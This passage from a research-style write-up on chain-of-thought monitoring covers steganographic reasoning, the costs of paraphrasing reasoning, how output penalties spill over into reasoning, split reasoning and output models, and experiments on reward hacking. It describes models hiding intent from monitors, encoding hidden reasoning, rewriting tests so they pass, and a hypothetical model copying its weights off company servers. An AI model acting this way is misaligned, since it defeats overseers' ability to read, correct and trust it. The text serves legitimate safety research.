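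In most respects, these experiments make steganographic reasoning easier than it would be in practice. The researchers asked for it explicitly, usually supplied the code, and used hidden problems far simpler than planning an act of sabotage. But the experiments may underestimate the strongest models, because the researchers could afford reinforcement learning only on small and mid-sized models and tested frontier models only through prompts. On the knapsack problem, GPT-5.5 and the larger Qwen model succeeded where weaker models failed, so the skill may become easier to acquire as models improve. A code as convenient as the knapsack choices might also exist that works in any text, though Schulz and colleagues think this unlikely. They would like frontier developers to try the same training on their own models.

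## What paraphrasing costs in performance, computing and time

Adding a paraphraser to a reasoning model may make its answers worse and may make it learn more slowly. It also requires extra computing and delays each answer. Researchers have measured the effect on answers several times, but there are only estimates from 2023 for computing and delay, and nobody seems to have published a measurement of slower learning.

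### Quality of finished answers

In the 2023 tests, GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer, and a model's score was the share of comparisons its answers won. Roger and Greenblatt report that paraphrasing by GPT-3.5-Turbo lowered both GPT-4's and GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores by 8% on AlpacaEval, a collection of open-ended requests. On the AQUA-RAT mathematics problems, the loss was very small compared with the gap between the two models. Answers lost quality even when they contained no hidden message, so paraphrasing would make an honest model's answers worse too.

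The two collections differ in how much the wording matters. A solution to an algebra problem is good if the steps are right and easy to follow, and a weaker model can often restate steps that it couldn't have found. Roger and Greenblatt expect a negligible loss when a strong model is useful mainly for its insights, which they think is often true in programming, planning, mathematics, medicine and law. They expect a real loss when the exact wording matters, as in writing poetry or making a text clearer. The AQUA-RAT result may slightly understate the loss, because the judge ignored whether the final answer was correct.

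These scores are only a rough guide to the effect of paraphrasing a chain of thought. If users never see the reasoning, clumsy wording does no harm there unless the model is drafting a poem or a line of code. The more relevant measure is whether the model still reaches the right answer after reading the paraphrased reasoning.

### Accuracy after rewriting unfinished reasoning

*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) provides the most direct measurements. The researchers used nine open-weight reasoning models and 600 competition mathematics problems that all nine had solved. They cut each chain of thought at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and had another model rewrite everything before the cut. The original model then continued from the rewritten text eight times, and passed if at least five of the eight answers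 were correct.

The models still solved most problems, but paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any of the other six changes the researchers tried, which included inserting random characters and adding a false mathematical fact. On science and logic problems, irrelevant insertions lowered accuracy the most, and paraphrasing caused smaller losses in some models.

Von Recum and colleagues trace the loss to missing expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". About 15% of sentences expressed doubt in the original reasoning, compared with about 7% in the rewritten text and near 8% in the models' own continuations of it. The models apparently picked up the paraphraser's confident style and checked their work less. On the logic problems, adding "Wait" right after the rewritten text raised the pass rate by 3 percentage points when the rewrite covered the first tenth of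 the reasoning, but by only 0.2 points when it covered the first nine tenths.

A different prompt might avoid some of this loss. *Incorporating Self-Rewriting into Large Language Model Reasoning Reinforcement* (2025) describes a training method with a rewriting prompt that allows sentences of reflection and hesitation. It also requires the rewriter to keep the original format and style, which would preserve any hidden code that depends on them. To protect accuracy, a developer would have to decide which features of style to keep, and each of them could carry hidden information.

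Paraphrasing a single step seems to do less harm than paraphrasing a whole chain. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that paraphrasing one step generally disturbed the model's later activations less than deleting the step or replacing it with filler. Even when experimenters altered an important step, the model could often recover the answer from other steps. Such recovery is harder when the whole chain is rewritten, because a systematic change, such as removing doubt, affects every step the model might use to recover.

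None of these models had been trained with a paraphraser. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that training makes a difference, citing a test in the system card for Anthropic's Mythos model. In that test, a base model performed about as well after fine-tuning on paraphrased reasoning as after fine-tuning on the original reasoning. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet test had a similar result. In both tests, the models were fine-tuned on paraphrased reasoning but then reasoned without a paraphraser, so the results don't show how well a model would perform if a paraphraser rewrote its reasoning as it worked.

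### Unfamiliar formats and lost encodings

In Fabien Roger's rough experiment, marked blocks alone lowered the model's accuracy on the MATH problems by 7%, without any paraphrasing. The drop was therefore not caused by the loss of a hidden code, though someone could easily misread it that way.

If he had gone straight to paraphrasing each block, he would have seen the combined result of at least three effects:

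observed loss = unfamiliar format + damaged meaning + lost encoding

Only the last of these is evidence of encoded reasoning. The format alone lowered performance by more than 5 points, the gap that Roger said would worry him very much in a comparison of fine-tuned models. An experimenter can estimate the format's effect by putting the original text in the same blocks, and can reduce it by first fine-tuning the model on the new format. The effect of damaged meaning is harder to isolate. Von Recum and colleagues compared 100 rewrites with the originals by hand and concluded that the rewrites kept the meaning, but the loss of the originals' doubt still lowered accuracy.

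### Estimates of computing and delay from 2023

In October 2023, using GPT-3.5-Turbo to paraphrase GPT-4's output raised the price of running GPT-4 by only 5%, according to Roger and Greenblatt. The delay was a bigger problem because GPT-3.5-Turbo was only twice as fast as GPT-4. Rewriting a text took half as long as writing it, so the user had to wait 50% longer.

Both models and their prices are now out of date, but the contrast between price and delay could easily recur, since a much cheaper model isn't always much faster. The estimates also leave out the extra computation needed when a model has to continue from the rewritten text. Its cache holds activations for the original text, so it has to process the new text to compute new ones.

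### A worked example

The following figures illustrate one reinforcement-learning episode. They are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, and real prices and speeds will differ.

- The model writes 20,000 reasoning tokens at 100 tokens per second, which takes 200 seconds. Writing one token costs 1 unit, so the reasoning costs 20,000 units.
- The paraphraser charges a tenth of the price, runs at twice the speed, and produces a text of the same length.
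- For both models, reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one and is 100 times as fast.
- Each call to the paraphraser adds 1 second of overhead.
- The prompt and the final answer are left out.

With a single rewrite at the end, it costs 400 units for the paraphraser to read the text and 2,000 for it to write its version. The reasoning model then reads that version, which costs another 4,000. The total is 6,400 units, which adds 32% to the original cost. A price quoted for the paraphraser alone would leave out the reasoning model's reading, which is more than half of the added cost.

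Splitting the reasoning into ten chunks of 2,000 tokens need not take any more computation. When the paraphraser rewrites the newest chunk, the activations for the earlier chunks remain valid, so both models still process each chunk once. Computation rises sharply if the software discards the reasoning model's whole cache after every chunk, because the model then has to read texts of 2,000, 4,000 and so on up to 20,000 tokens, or 110,000 in total. If the paraphraser also starts from the beginning each time, it has to read and rewrite 110,000 tokens too.

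| Arrangement | Extra cost in units | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|
| One rewrite at the end | 6,400 (32%) | 104 seconds (52%) |
| One rewrite at the end, in ten parts at the same time | 6,400 (32%) | 13 seconds (7%) |
| Ten chunks, each rewritten once | 6,400 (32%) | 113 seconds (57%) |
| Ten chunks, with the whole cache discarded each time | 24,400 (122%) | 122 seconds (61%) |
| Ten chunks, with the whole text so far rewritten each time | 35,200 (176%) | 577 seconds (288%) |

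Sheffield and colleagues describe a version like the one in the last row, in which the paraphraser rewrites the whole reasoning trace after every step or every few steps. They warn that frequent paraphrasing would probably make a model much more expensive to run, partly because it ruins the cache. Rewriting each chunk only once avoids most of that expense, but any hidden code that survives the rewrite stays in the context.

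A developer who waits until the reasoning is finished can split the text among ten copies of the paraphraser, which cuts the delay in the table from 104 seconds to 13. Paraphrasing each chunk during the reasoning is safer but slower, because the model has to read the new version of one chunk before it can write the next, so the chunks can't be paraphrased in parallel.

### From one episode to a training run

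The extra cost grows in proportion to the number of episodes. At $10 per million reasoning tokens, the reasoning for one million such episodes would cost $200,000. Rewriting each chunk once would add $64,000, and rewriting the whole text every time would add $352,000.

Delay matters less in training than when a user is waiting, because the hardware can work on other episodes while one is being paraphrased. But episodes that take longer may finish after the model's weights have changed several times, so they contain reasoning from an older version of the model.

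The weight updates also take more computation. Without a paraphraser, each update processes the 20,000 reasoning tokens once. With one, it processes both the original reasoning, which gets credit for the reward, and the rewritten text that later steps depended on, so even efficient software has to process 40,000 tokens. Software that treats each of the ten chunks and the final answer as a separate training example would process about 130,000.

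*InftyThink+* (2026) uses separate examples of this kind to teach a model to reason in rounds, each starting from the model's own summary of the earlier ones. During fine-tuning, this summary is part of the context, but the model isn't trained to reproduce it. The same approach would suit a paraphraser's text, although the model would still have to process that text. Reasoning in rounds can also save computing because a summary is shorter than what it replaces, whereas a paraphrase is usually about as long as the original.

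### Noisier rewards and unfamiliar text

Paraphrasing makes the reward a less reliable measure of how good the reasoning was. Suppose a piece of reasoning leads to the right answer 98% of the time, but one paraphrase in ten spoils it completely. Its success rate falls to 0.9 × 98%, or about 88%. The variance of a 0-or-1 reward with success rate Q is Q(1 − Q), so the variance rises from about 0.02 to 0.10. The developer would need about five times as many attempts to measure the value of that reasoning as precisely as before. The effect on a whole training run should be smaller, because rewards already vary a great deal between problems and between attempts.

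Averaging over five rewrites would bring the variance back to about 0.02. In the worked example, using five final rewrites instead of one would raise the overhead from 32% to 152%, not counting the additional answers.

A developer could train a paraphraser to spoil fewer answers, with a penalty for spoiled answers as Anwar and colleagues used, and then freeze it. This training takes extra computation. In their method, each rewrite requires a new answer from two models, and each original text requires three more answers for comparison.

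The model also has to learn to continue from text that it didn't write. This may lower its success rate at first, as it did for von Recum's models, and some of the early training would go into adjusting to the paraphraser. If the paraphraser makes the model's text sound more confident, the model might learn to express its doubts as factual statements, such as "I have not yet checked this result", which a faithful paraphrase should keep. No experiment has tested whether models learn to do this.

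### The argument that chains of thought would get longer

Paraphrasing might also teach models to write more. Suppose a model has to carry B bits of intermediate results through its reasoning, and c useful bits per token survive the paraphraser. The chain needs at least B/c tokens. If paraphrasing reduces c by a fifth, a chain of 20,000 tokens has to grow to 25,000. With the prices in the worked example, the total cost would be 1.25 × 1.32 = 1.65 times the cost without a paraphraser.

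This applies only if the model was using something that the paraphraser removes. A model that reasons in plain language loses little from a faithful rewrite and has no reason to write more. An unreliable paraphraser could still lengthen the model's reasoning, because it might learn to repeat important points in case one gets lost.

Critics go further and argue that a paraphraser makes all reasoning take longer, so a model with bad intentions would think for longer without scheming any less. The reply is that it lengthens hidden reasoning more. Suppose a model could write sound code in 100 steps but needs 300 to work out a subtle security flaw. Without a paraphraser, it can do the extra reasoning alongside the ordinary coding by encoding it in how it words each step. With a perfect paraphraser, it can encode hidden reasoning only in its choice of what to say next, and those choices must still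 make sense as ordinary programming. This reply seems right, but it depends partly on overseers noticing that the task took too long. If paraphrasing made every chain of thought longer, a long one would look less suspicious.

The available measurements don't settle whether reasoning chains would get longer. In von Recum and colleagues' experiment, paraphrasing made the reasoning 22% to 62% shorter in seven of the nine models, apparently because the models expressed less doubt. In the other two, the reasoning became more than three times as long. One of those, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, wrote far more after every kind of change, so paraphrasing probably wasn't the specific cause. These models had no chance to adapt to paraphrasing, whereas the argument is about what a model learns over many episodes.

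Longer chains would also tempt developers to penalise length, which is one of the pressures that might produce codes. Sheffield and colleagues mention a similar worry, that tightly limiting how many tokens a model produces at once could encourage it to pack more information into each token. They are unsure how much weight to give this worry.

No published training run has measured how many more episodes a model would need with a paraphraser, how long its chains would become, or how capable it would be at the end. The total computing needed for such a run depends on all three, so it is also unmeasured. Comparing two otherwise identical runs, one with a paraphraser and one without, would provide the first measurements.

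### Who would pay

Paraphrasing makes training slower and more expensive for the developer and makes users wait longer for answers, while much of the benefit goes to people outside the company who would be harmed by a model that hides its reasoning. A competitor that leaves out the paraphraser can train more cheaply and respond sooner. A 32% increase in the cost of reasoning might be tolerable if every developer accepted it, but one company would find it hard to justify without evidence that its models use codes. Developers are therefore most likely to keep paraphrasing where delay matters little and a hidden plan could do great harm.

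The disadvantage could also grow over time. Roger and Greenblatt point out that if models came to think much better in vectors than in words, a developer who kept them to text would fall further and further behind. This applies to text-based oversight in general, but a paraphraser is useful only to a developer who keeps models to text. Using a frozen model for part of the work adds a smaller disadvantage because, as *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* notes, the frozen part can't improve along with the rest.

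### Cheaper partial uses

Paraphrasing a random tenth of the episodes would reduce the overhead in the worked example from 32% to about 3%, but it would do little to discourage a useful code. If a perfect paraphraser destroyed the code from the 2023 sycophancy experiment in one episode out of ten, average agreement with the user would fall only from 80% to 77.4%, and training would still strongly favour the code. Occasional paraphrasing could make training favour readable reasoning only where it already works about as well as the code.

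Sampling is more useful as a warning system. In a run of one million episodes, a developer could compare the average reward of the 100,000 paraphrased episodes with that of the rest. If the reward is 0 or 1, the standard error of the difference would be at most about 0.17 percentage points, far smaller than in a test on 1,500 problems. A steady gap might arise only because the format is unfamiliar or the paraphrasing damaged the meaning. A gap that grew during training would be more worrying, because the model might be learning to depend on its exact wording.

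Another option is to train without a paraphraser and add one afterwards. The *Roadmap* suggests that if performance doesn't fall when the paraphraser is added, the developer can have some confidence that the deployed model isn't using encoded reasoning. If training without a paraphraser does produce codes, the *Roadmap* proposes training with one paraphraser and deploying with a very different one, in the hope that a code adapted to the first would fail against the second. This approach still requires running a paraphraser during training.

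Tests take even less computing. Even if each solution were 20,000 tokens long, rewriting 10,000 finished solutions, as Anthropic did for *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, would need as much computing from the paraphraser as rewriting the reasoning in 1,200 of the example's episodes. The developer would also have to fine-tune two models. A test like this can reveal that a model depends on wording, but it puts no pressure on the model to avoid doing so.

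The *Roadmap* also proposes a substitute for paraphrasing, called trusted KV caching, that adds computing but no delay. A frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning reads the text as it appears, and the model in training uses the copy's stored activations in place of its own. If reinforcement learning has taught the model to attach a new meaning to some phrase, the copy's activations won't carry that meaning to later tokens. The two models run at the same time, and the frozen one needs less memory because it computes no gradients. But it is as large as the model in training, so it would probably use more computing than a small paraphraser.

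For deployed models, Sheffield and colleagues suggest using paraphrasing only for important security applications or for models that monitor others. They also propose spot checks that compare a model's behaviour with and without paraphrasing. These could catch a model that has to think carefully about sabotaging each of many research papers, because the sabotage would happen often enough to appear in the sample. But the checks could easily miss a model that uses a code only once, for example to copy its own weights off the company's servers.

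## How separating the two models changes what training rewards

Splitting a system into a reasoning model and an output model only partly protects the reasoning from a penalty on final outputs. For full protection, the developer also has to keep the penalty out of the reasoning model's reward.

### An output penalty in a single model

Consider a single model, without a paraphraser, that reads a task x, writes reasoning z and then writes an output y. Its reward is a task score minus an output penalty:

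r = r_task − p_out

lukemarks and colleagues used a reward of this kind. A correct answer earned 1 point, and each use of a forbidden word in the output cost points, up to a maximum. The grader sees only the output, so z affects the reward only through y.

Let g_z stand for ∇ log π(z | x), the direction in which to change the weights to make the reasoning more probable, and g_y for ∇ log π(y | x, z), the same for the output. The policy gradient is

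∇J = E[ (r_task − p_out) · (g_z + g_y) ]

Multiplied out, it has four terms:

∇J = E[ r_task · g_z + r_task · g_y − p_out · g_z − p_out · g_y ]

Ordinary training software produces all four. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, for example, the software applies the same baseline-adjusted reward to every token of an attempt, in both the reasoning and the output.

The developer wants the term −p_out · g_y, which makes the offending output less probable. But in a single model, this term also changes the weights that produce the reasoning, so the reasoning may change too, an effect lukemarks and colleagues call parametric spillover. The term −p_out · g_z makes the reasoning that came before the offending output less probable, which they call conditional spillover.

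### Parametric spillover

Suppose the model takes one training step of size η using only the term −p_out · g_y. To a first approximation, the log-probability of any piece of reasoning z* then changes by

−η · p_out · (g_z* · g_y)

where g_z* · g_y is the inner product of the two gradients. It is positive when the change in weights that would make the output more probable would also make z* more probable. If the output admits "I read the answer from the file" and z* contains the same admission, the inner product is probably positive, and punishing the admission in outputs makes it rarer in reasoning.

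The size of the effect depends on how differently the model treats the two kinds of text. If it has learned to treat reasoning as a private draft and the output as a public statement, the gradients from the two may have little in common. If a small model has never learned the difference, training is likely to change both together.

Penalizing single words probably exaggerates the overlap. In a comment on the research note by lukemarks and colleagues, the researcher Tomek Korbak pointed out that a model can avoid a word by lowering the last-layer weights that control its probability in every context. More complicated kinds of concealment have no such shortcut. He also suggested giving the reasoning and the output separate vocabularies. This would block the shortcut, but the other layers would still be shared, so a general tendency to conceal information could spread through them.

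### Conditional spillover

Conditional spillover doesn't depend on shared weights. Let p̄(x, z) be the average penalty on the outputs that follow reasoning z. Averaging over those outputs gives

E[ −p_out · g_z ] = E[ −p̄(x, z) · g_z ]

Training would produce this same gradient if a grader read the reasoning and deducted p̄(x, z) points for it. The developer has kept graders from seeing the reasoning, but the outputs give them indirect information about it.

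If every piece of reasoning led to the same average penalty, p̄ would act like a baseline and leave the expected gradient unchanged. The pressure comes entirely from differences in p̄, which are likely because language models tend to repeat what is already in their context. A model that has just written "ground truth" several times in its reasoning is more likely to use that phrase in its output, and training can reduce the penalty by removing the phrase from both.

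### The equations for two models

Now let one model with weights θ write the reasoning, and another with weights φ write the output. If both still receive the combined reward, their gradients are

reasoning model: ∇_θ J = E[ (r_task − p_out) · ∇_θ log π_θ(z | x) ]

output model: ∇_φ J = E[ (r_task − p_out) · ∇_φ log π_φ(y | x, z) ]

Given the reasoning, the probability of the output doesn't depend on the reasoning model's weights, θ, so its gradient with respect to θ is zero. The update that teaches the output model discretion therefore doesn't change θ, which prevents parametric spillover.

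But p_out is still in the reasoning model's gradient, so conditional spillover continues. The reasoning model gets more reward when its text makes it easy for the output model to write something acceptable. lukemarks and colleagues tested this version, training the two models in tandem, and left conditional spillover for later work.

In the discussion that followed, one of the researchers proposed a correction, which is to drop the penalty from the reasoning model's update:

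reasoning model: E[ r_task · ∇_θ log π_θ(z | x) ]

output model: E[ (r_task − p_out) · ∇_φ log π_φ(y | x, z) ]

Separating the models removes the penalty from the reasoning model's update, so the two models no longer maximise the same quantity. For any given output model, the reasoning model's update is the exact gradient of the expected task score, while the output model's update still balances task success against how the output looks.

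The change to the software is small. For each attempt, the software compares the task score with the group's average task score, and the total reward with the group's average total reward. It applies the task score comparison to the reasoning tokens and the total reward comparison to the output tokens.

A developer can also separate the training signals for reasoning and output within a single model. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar separation for another purpose. One of its training objectives makes the reasoning more informative about the output, and its gradient applies only to reasoning tokens. Another limits changes in the output, and its gradient applies only to output tokens. Masking gradients this way controls which tokens get credit, but every token still trains the same weights, so a masked output penalty could still cause parametric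 spillover.

| Arrangement | Parametric spillover | Conditional spillover |
|---|---|---|
| One model, combined reward | Possible | Possible |
| One model, corrected update | Possible | Blocked |
| Two models, combined reward | Blocked | Possible |
| Two models, corrected update | Blocked | Blocked |

### A worked example

Suppose the reasoning model takes a shortcut on a coding task that it knows the user might dislike. It can either mention the shortcut in its reasoning (frank reasoning) or leave it out (discreet reasoning). Either way, the result is correct 80% of the time, and a correct result earns 1 point. The grader reads only the output and deducts 1 point if it looks bad, which happens 40% of the time after frank reasoning and 10% after discreet reasoning.

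| | Frank reasoning | Discreet reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average task score | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average penalty | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Average reward for the reasoning model, combined reward | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Average reward for the reasoning model, corrected update | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With the combined reward, discreet reasoning has an advantage of 0.30 points, all from the penalty, even though no grader reads the reasoning. Separate weights don't change this calculation.

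If the model starts out frank 90% of the time, the average total reward is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 0.43. A frank attempt that solves the task but is penalized gets a total reward of 0, which is 0.43 below average, so training makes its reasoning less likely. Training does the same to a discreet attempt that fails the task without a penalty. With the corrected update, the successful frank attempt scores 1 against an average of 0.8, so training makes its reasoning more likely.

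The advantage accumulates over repeated updates. In the simplest model, the only adjustable number is the log-odds that the reasoning is discreet. With a learning rate of 0.1, applying the average update repeatedly would raise the share of discreet reasoning from 10% to 90% in about 890 steps. The corrected update is zero on average, so the share stays near 10%, apart from random variation.

The corrected update stops punishing frankness but does not reward it. If the model has already become discreet, either through earlier training or because people often leave out embarrassing details in the text it learned from, the corrected update will not make it frank.

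The gap between 40% and 10% could also shrink during training. As the output model learns to write acceptable text regardless of what it has read, the penalty might fall to 5% after both kinds of reasoning. Conditional spillover would then stop, even with the combined reward. But the reasoning model may have changed its habits by then, and how much it changes depends on which model learns faster.

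### Separating the task score from appearance

The corrected update works only if the developer can score task success separately from appearance. This is easiest when software can check the result, for example by running a program's tests or comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. These checks don't depend on how the accompanying explanation reads.

Even then, the output's appearance can accidentally affect the task score. If a language model judges whether a coding task succeeded and reads the agent's summary as well as its code, a confident summary may raise the score. Showing the judge only the code and test results would be safer. lukemarks and colleagues did the reverse for their penalty in a task where the model could run commands. They removed the commands so that the penalty's judge saw only the model's explanation of what it was doing.

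Some penalties belong in the task score because they concern what the system did. If an agent deletes a failing test, a check of the files can detect the deletion, and the penalty can reasonably train both models. But a penalty for an output that admits to the deletion should train only the output model, because the reasoning model could avoid that penalty by deleting the test without mentioning it.

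Refusals are harder to classify. If a user asks for help with a weapon and the developer treats a harmful answer as a fault of appearance, only the output model learns to refuse, and the reasoning model may still work out the full answer. If the developer treats a harmful answer as a task failure, the reasoning model learns to reason towards refusal. Most developers would probably want that, but the reasoning model would then get a higher reward whenever the grader mistook a harmful answer for a harmless one. The grader would also have to judge the answer's content, because penalizing alarming words would again train the reasoning model on appearance.

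Human preference ratings break the condition. In the usual method, people see two outputs and pick the one they prefer, and the developer trains a reward model to predict their choices. The reward model gives each output a score s, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers output 1 to output 2 is

1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

People choose between whole outputs, so each choice reflects correctness, tone, length and anything else the rater liked or disliked. If raters' preferences follow s = r_task − p_out, the developer can recover s from the comparisons, up to a constant, but not r_task and p_out separately. In the worked example, a correct result with an awkward admission and a wrong result that reads well both score 0. If the developer uses s as the task score in the corrected update, the update includes the penalty again, and discreet reasoning regains its full advantage of 0.30.

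This is a serious limitation, because developers use preference ratings for tasks with no checkable answer, such as giving advice or writing an essay. One solution is to train the reasoning model only on checkable tasks and use ratings only for the output model. The reasoning model would then have to get better at advice by training on mathematics and programming, and those skills may not carry over well.

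A developer could also ask raters separately whether an answer is correct and whether they like how it reads. This would help, but people are more likely to believe a well-written answer, so the writing would still have some effect on the correctness ratings. Alternatively, a fixed model could rewrite all answers in the same plain style before anyone judges their correctness. That would remove differences in tone but wouldn't fix omissions that make an answer look better than it is.

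The task score also has to reward what the developer wants. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* reports that a wrong output reward can make reasoning less monitorable even without a penalty on how the reasoning looks. Its test cases imitate known faults in real rewards, including a preference for long answers and biases in preference data. Neither separate weights nor the corrected update fixes this, because both models still receive the faulty r_task.

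### Pressure from outside the equations

The equations assume that p_out depends only on x and y. A bug like the one at Anthropic that Redwood Research describes would violate this assumption. With the corrected update, a penalty mistakenly computed from z would at least not train the reasoning model, unless the bug also affected the task score.

Developers' choices can also put pressure on the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues warn that if developers use chain-of-thought monitoring to find and patch flaws in training environments, this might put evolutionary pressure on the reasoning across several training runs. Selecting systems by their outputs could have a similar effect. If a developer trained ten split systems with the corrected update and kept the one whose outputs looked best, it might keep the one whose reasoning model reveals the least, even though the penalty never entered that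 model's gradient. The developer would avoid this by choosing the reasoning model by its task score and the output model by how its outputs look.

### How capable the output model should be

A weak output model is cheaper to run and less able to work out a deception by itself. Its job is easier than the reasoning model's, since it only has to turn finished reasoning into an answer. But if it often misreads advanced arguments, training will push the reasoning model to use simpler ones, as would happen with a weak paraphraser, or to write out the complete answer for the output model to copy.

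If the output model merely copied the reasoning model's draft, much of the purpose of separating them would be lost, because frank passages in the draft would often reach the user and be penalized. Under the combined reward, frank reasoning would then be penalized much more than discreet reasoning, which would put strong pressure on the reasoning model to be discreet.

A weak output model can also make the corrected update favour discreet reasoning, because the reasoning model's task score depends on what the output model does with its text. Suppose the output model can't describe the shortcut acceptably and has learned to avoid the penalty by leaving out part of the answer whenever the reasoning mentions the shortcut. Task success might fall to 70% after frank reasoning and stay at 80% after discreet reasoning. The corrected update would then favour discreet reasoning by 0.10 points. The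 reasoning model's update contains no penalty, but the penalty still affects the task score by changing how the output model behaves. The output model therefore needs to be able to turn frank reasoning into an acceptable output without doing the task worse. A developer could test this by giving it frank and discreet versions of the same reasoning and comparing the task scores.

A strong output model would pass this test more easily, but it could also ignore the reasoning and solve the task itself. The reasoning that overseers read would then no longer explain the answer. Training a strong output model to look acceptable could also make it good at concealing things from users. Forbidding the output model to write its own reasoning limits what it can work out, although it can still do some thinking as it writes a long output.

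### How much of the reasoning the output model reads

If the output model reads all of the reasoning, it has the best chance of writing an accurate answer that includes any uncertainty expressed there. But it also reads every frank remark, and some will affect its wording.

If the output model reads only the reasoning model's conclusion, earlier remarks can influence the output only through that conclusion. In the worked example, this might bring the penalty rates after frank and discreet reasoning close together. The reasoning model would still learn to make its conclusion presentable if it received the combined reward. The output model also couldn't tell the user about a problem that appears only in the rest of the reasoning. With the corrected update, the penalty doesn't train the reasoning model, so there is less need to withhold the reasoning.

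Agents alternate between thinking and acting, so the developer also has to decide what the reasoning model sees after each turn. It needs to see what happened, but by default it would also see the output model's polished explanations. Models tend to pick up the style of text in their context, as von Recum and colleagues' models did with confident paraphrases, so the reasoning could become more discreet without any change in the reasoning model's weights. To avoid this, the developer could show it only the commands and their results. In training, the corrected update has to drop the penalty from the reasoning in every turn, because with the combined reward a penalty on the last output also counts against reasoning from the first turn.

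### When to train each model

Training both models together lets them adapt to each other, which should help performance. It also lets them develop a private code, because the output model can learn new meanings for the reasoning model's words. Neither separate weights nor the corrected update prevents this, because training rewards both models for using a code that raises the task score.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues train a single model with a partial safeguard. They penalise the model for changing which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning, compared with before this training, which discourages it from changing what the reasoning means. They chose this over holding the overall mix of outputs fixed, because a model could keep the same mix while changing what its reasoning means. A split system could apply the same penalty to the output model alone, but that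 model has to change how it responds to frank reasoning to become discreet, and a strict limit would get in the way.

The alternative is to train the models one after the other. The developer first trains the reasoning model with a frozen output model that writes plainly, and rewards only task success. The developer then freezes the reasoning model and trains the final output model with the penalty. The penalty can't affect the reasoning model, even indirectly through the output model's behaviour, because the reasoning model stops learning before the penalty begins. The frozen output model also can't learn a new code, so the reasoning model has to write in a way the output model already understands.

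This seems to be the safest order, though it probably lowers performance somewhat, since the reasoning model never learns to work with the output model that users will get. The developer also has to keep to this order for the life of the system. If the developer later resumes training the reasoning model alongside the discreet output model, the developer will need the corrected update again, and the output model will again affect task success.

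### Whether both models start from the same weights

Starting both models as copies of one model is convenient and doesn't reintroduce parametric spillover, because each update changes only one model's weights.

Two copies of the same model start with the same habits. If the developer splits a model that has already been trained with an output penalty, its reasoning may already avoid openly stating what the penalty discourages, and the split won't undo that. The developer should therefore split the model before any training that penalizes outputs. Copies are also likely to share any unusual associations between words, which would make a private code easier to establish. Two unrelated models would share fewer of these associations, but the output model might misread the reasoning more often.

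A developer can save memory by freezing one large model and training two adapters, which are small sets of added weights, one for reasoning and one for outputs. The equations for two models still apply because only the adapters' weights change. If the developer also trained the shared model on the combined reward, parametric spillover would return.

Adapters save less computation than memory. The output adapter changes the model's activations, so the system generally has to process the reasoning again before writing the output. Total computation should still be less than twice that of a single model of the same size, since even running both models on every token would only double it.

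The separation can also break down in the next generation of models. If a developer trains a new model on both the frank reasoning and the polished outputs, one set of weights learns both kinds of writing, and any later penalty on the model's outputs can also affect its reasoning. To avoid this, the developer would have to train the next reasoning model only on reasoning and the next output model only on outputs.

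## What experiments on output training and separate models have found

In the experiments published so far, penalizing a model's reasoning led it to hide its intent, and penalizing only the output of a smaller model also made its reasoning less open. Using separate models for reasoning and output reduced the second effect in some runs but not in others.

### Training against a monitor that reads the reasoning

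OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) is about reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a task or its grading to earn reward without doing what the developer wanted. OpenAI was training a reasoning model of the same class as o1 and o3-mini on programming tasks. In each task, the model started with a partly written code repository and had to make all the unit tests pass. It alternated between reasoning and actions, such as opening or editing a file. GPT-4o, given a simple prompt, monitored the model for attempts to subvert the tests.

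During training, the model found two hacks that affected nearly all the training environments, and staff had to patch the bugs behind them by hand. OpenAI compared a monitor that read the reasoning and the actions with one that read only the actions. The first caught far more hacks, including almost all of those the second caught.

OpenAI then lowered the model's reward whenever its reasoning triggered the monitor. The model solved more tasks honestly and cheated less often than a model trained without this penalty. But it still cheated, and the monitor missed almost all of it. In a published example, the unpenalized model writes in its reasoning that it will add a function to skip every test, and then adds it. In the matching example, the penalized model reasons at length about why a counter might increase at the wrong moment, and mentions changing the test only as an afterthought. It then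 replaces the test's check with a line that does nothing.

In this experiment, the monitor saw the model's reasoning but not its actions, and OpenAI acknowledges that such a crude hack could escape detection only for that reason. The experiment therefore shows that training can make reasoning useless to a monitor, but it does not show that the cheating had become undetectable.

OpenAI advised developers not to apply strong optimisation pressure directly to the reasoning of frontier models. Light pressure improved performance and behaviour in its experiments, but a developer would struggle to tell when a model had begun to hide its intent. For companies that want to show users acceptable reasoning, OpenAI suggested using a separate model to summarise or sanitise it. That separate model resembles an output model, but the reasoning model still writes the answer, so any penalty on the answer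 still trains the reasoning model.

### Penalizing only the output

If graders never see the reasoning, a model might stay frank there about things it has learned to keep out of its outputs. Korbak and colleagues hoped for something like this when they compared the chain of thought to internal activations. In July 2025, lukemarks and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using puzzles from the Reasoning Gym collection. They trained the model with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method.

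In the simplest task, the model reads which objects, such as a shiny metal cube, set off a detector, and then predicts whether a new object will. It reasons first, then answers with a brief explanation. The researchers penalized the word "detector" in the explanation, and it also became rarer in the reasoning. The word disappeared from the reasoning completely in one run, which the researchers describe as cherry-picked, but the effect was also clear across many runs. A model can solve the puzzle without that word, so an overseer would have lost little information.

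In the other task, the model could pass only by cheating. It saw a grid of 0s and 1s and had to submit the size of the largest island of connected 1s. It also had a terminal and a folder containing one file, a program that checks answers. The researchers had added a random nonzero number to the stored answer, so a correct count would fail. The model could cheat by looking up the stored answer or rewriting the program to accept anything.

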